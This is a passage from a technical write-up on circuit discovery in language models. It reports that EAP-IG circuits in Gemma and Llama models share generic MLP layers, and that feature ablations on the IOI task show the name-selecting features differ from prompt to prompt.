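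EAP-IG's circuits of heads and layers are necessary for their tasks but hardly specific to them. Ablating one task's circuit damages another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. The circuits consist largely of the same MLP layers, which make up over 93% of circuit units in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Such components may score high because they do work that every task needs.

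Neuron circuits are much more specific, but under EAP-IG a task's circuit contained a median of only 4% of the neurons selected for a given example, compared with 89% of the heads and layers. On IOI, ablating the neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy.

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma-2-2B with learned features as units. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by at least 160,000. The recurring features seem to encode the sentence template, and the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging credit over prompts would give each name-selecting feature little credit, although every answer depends on some of them.
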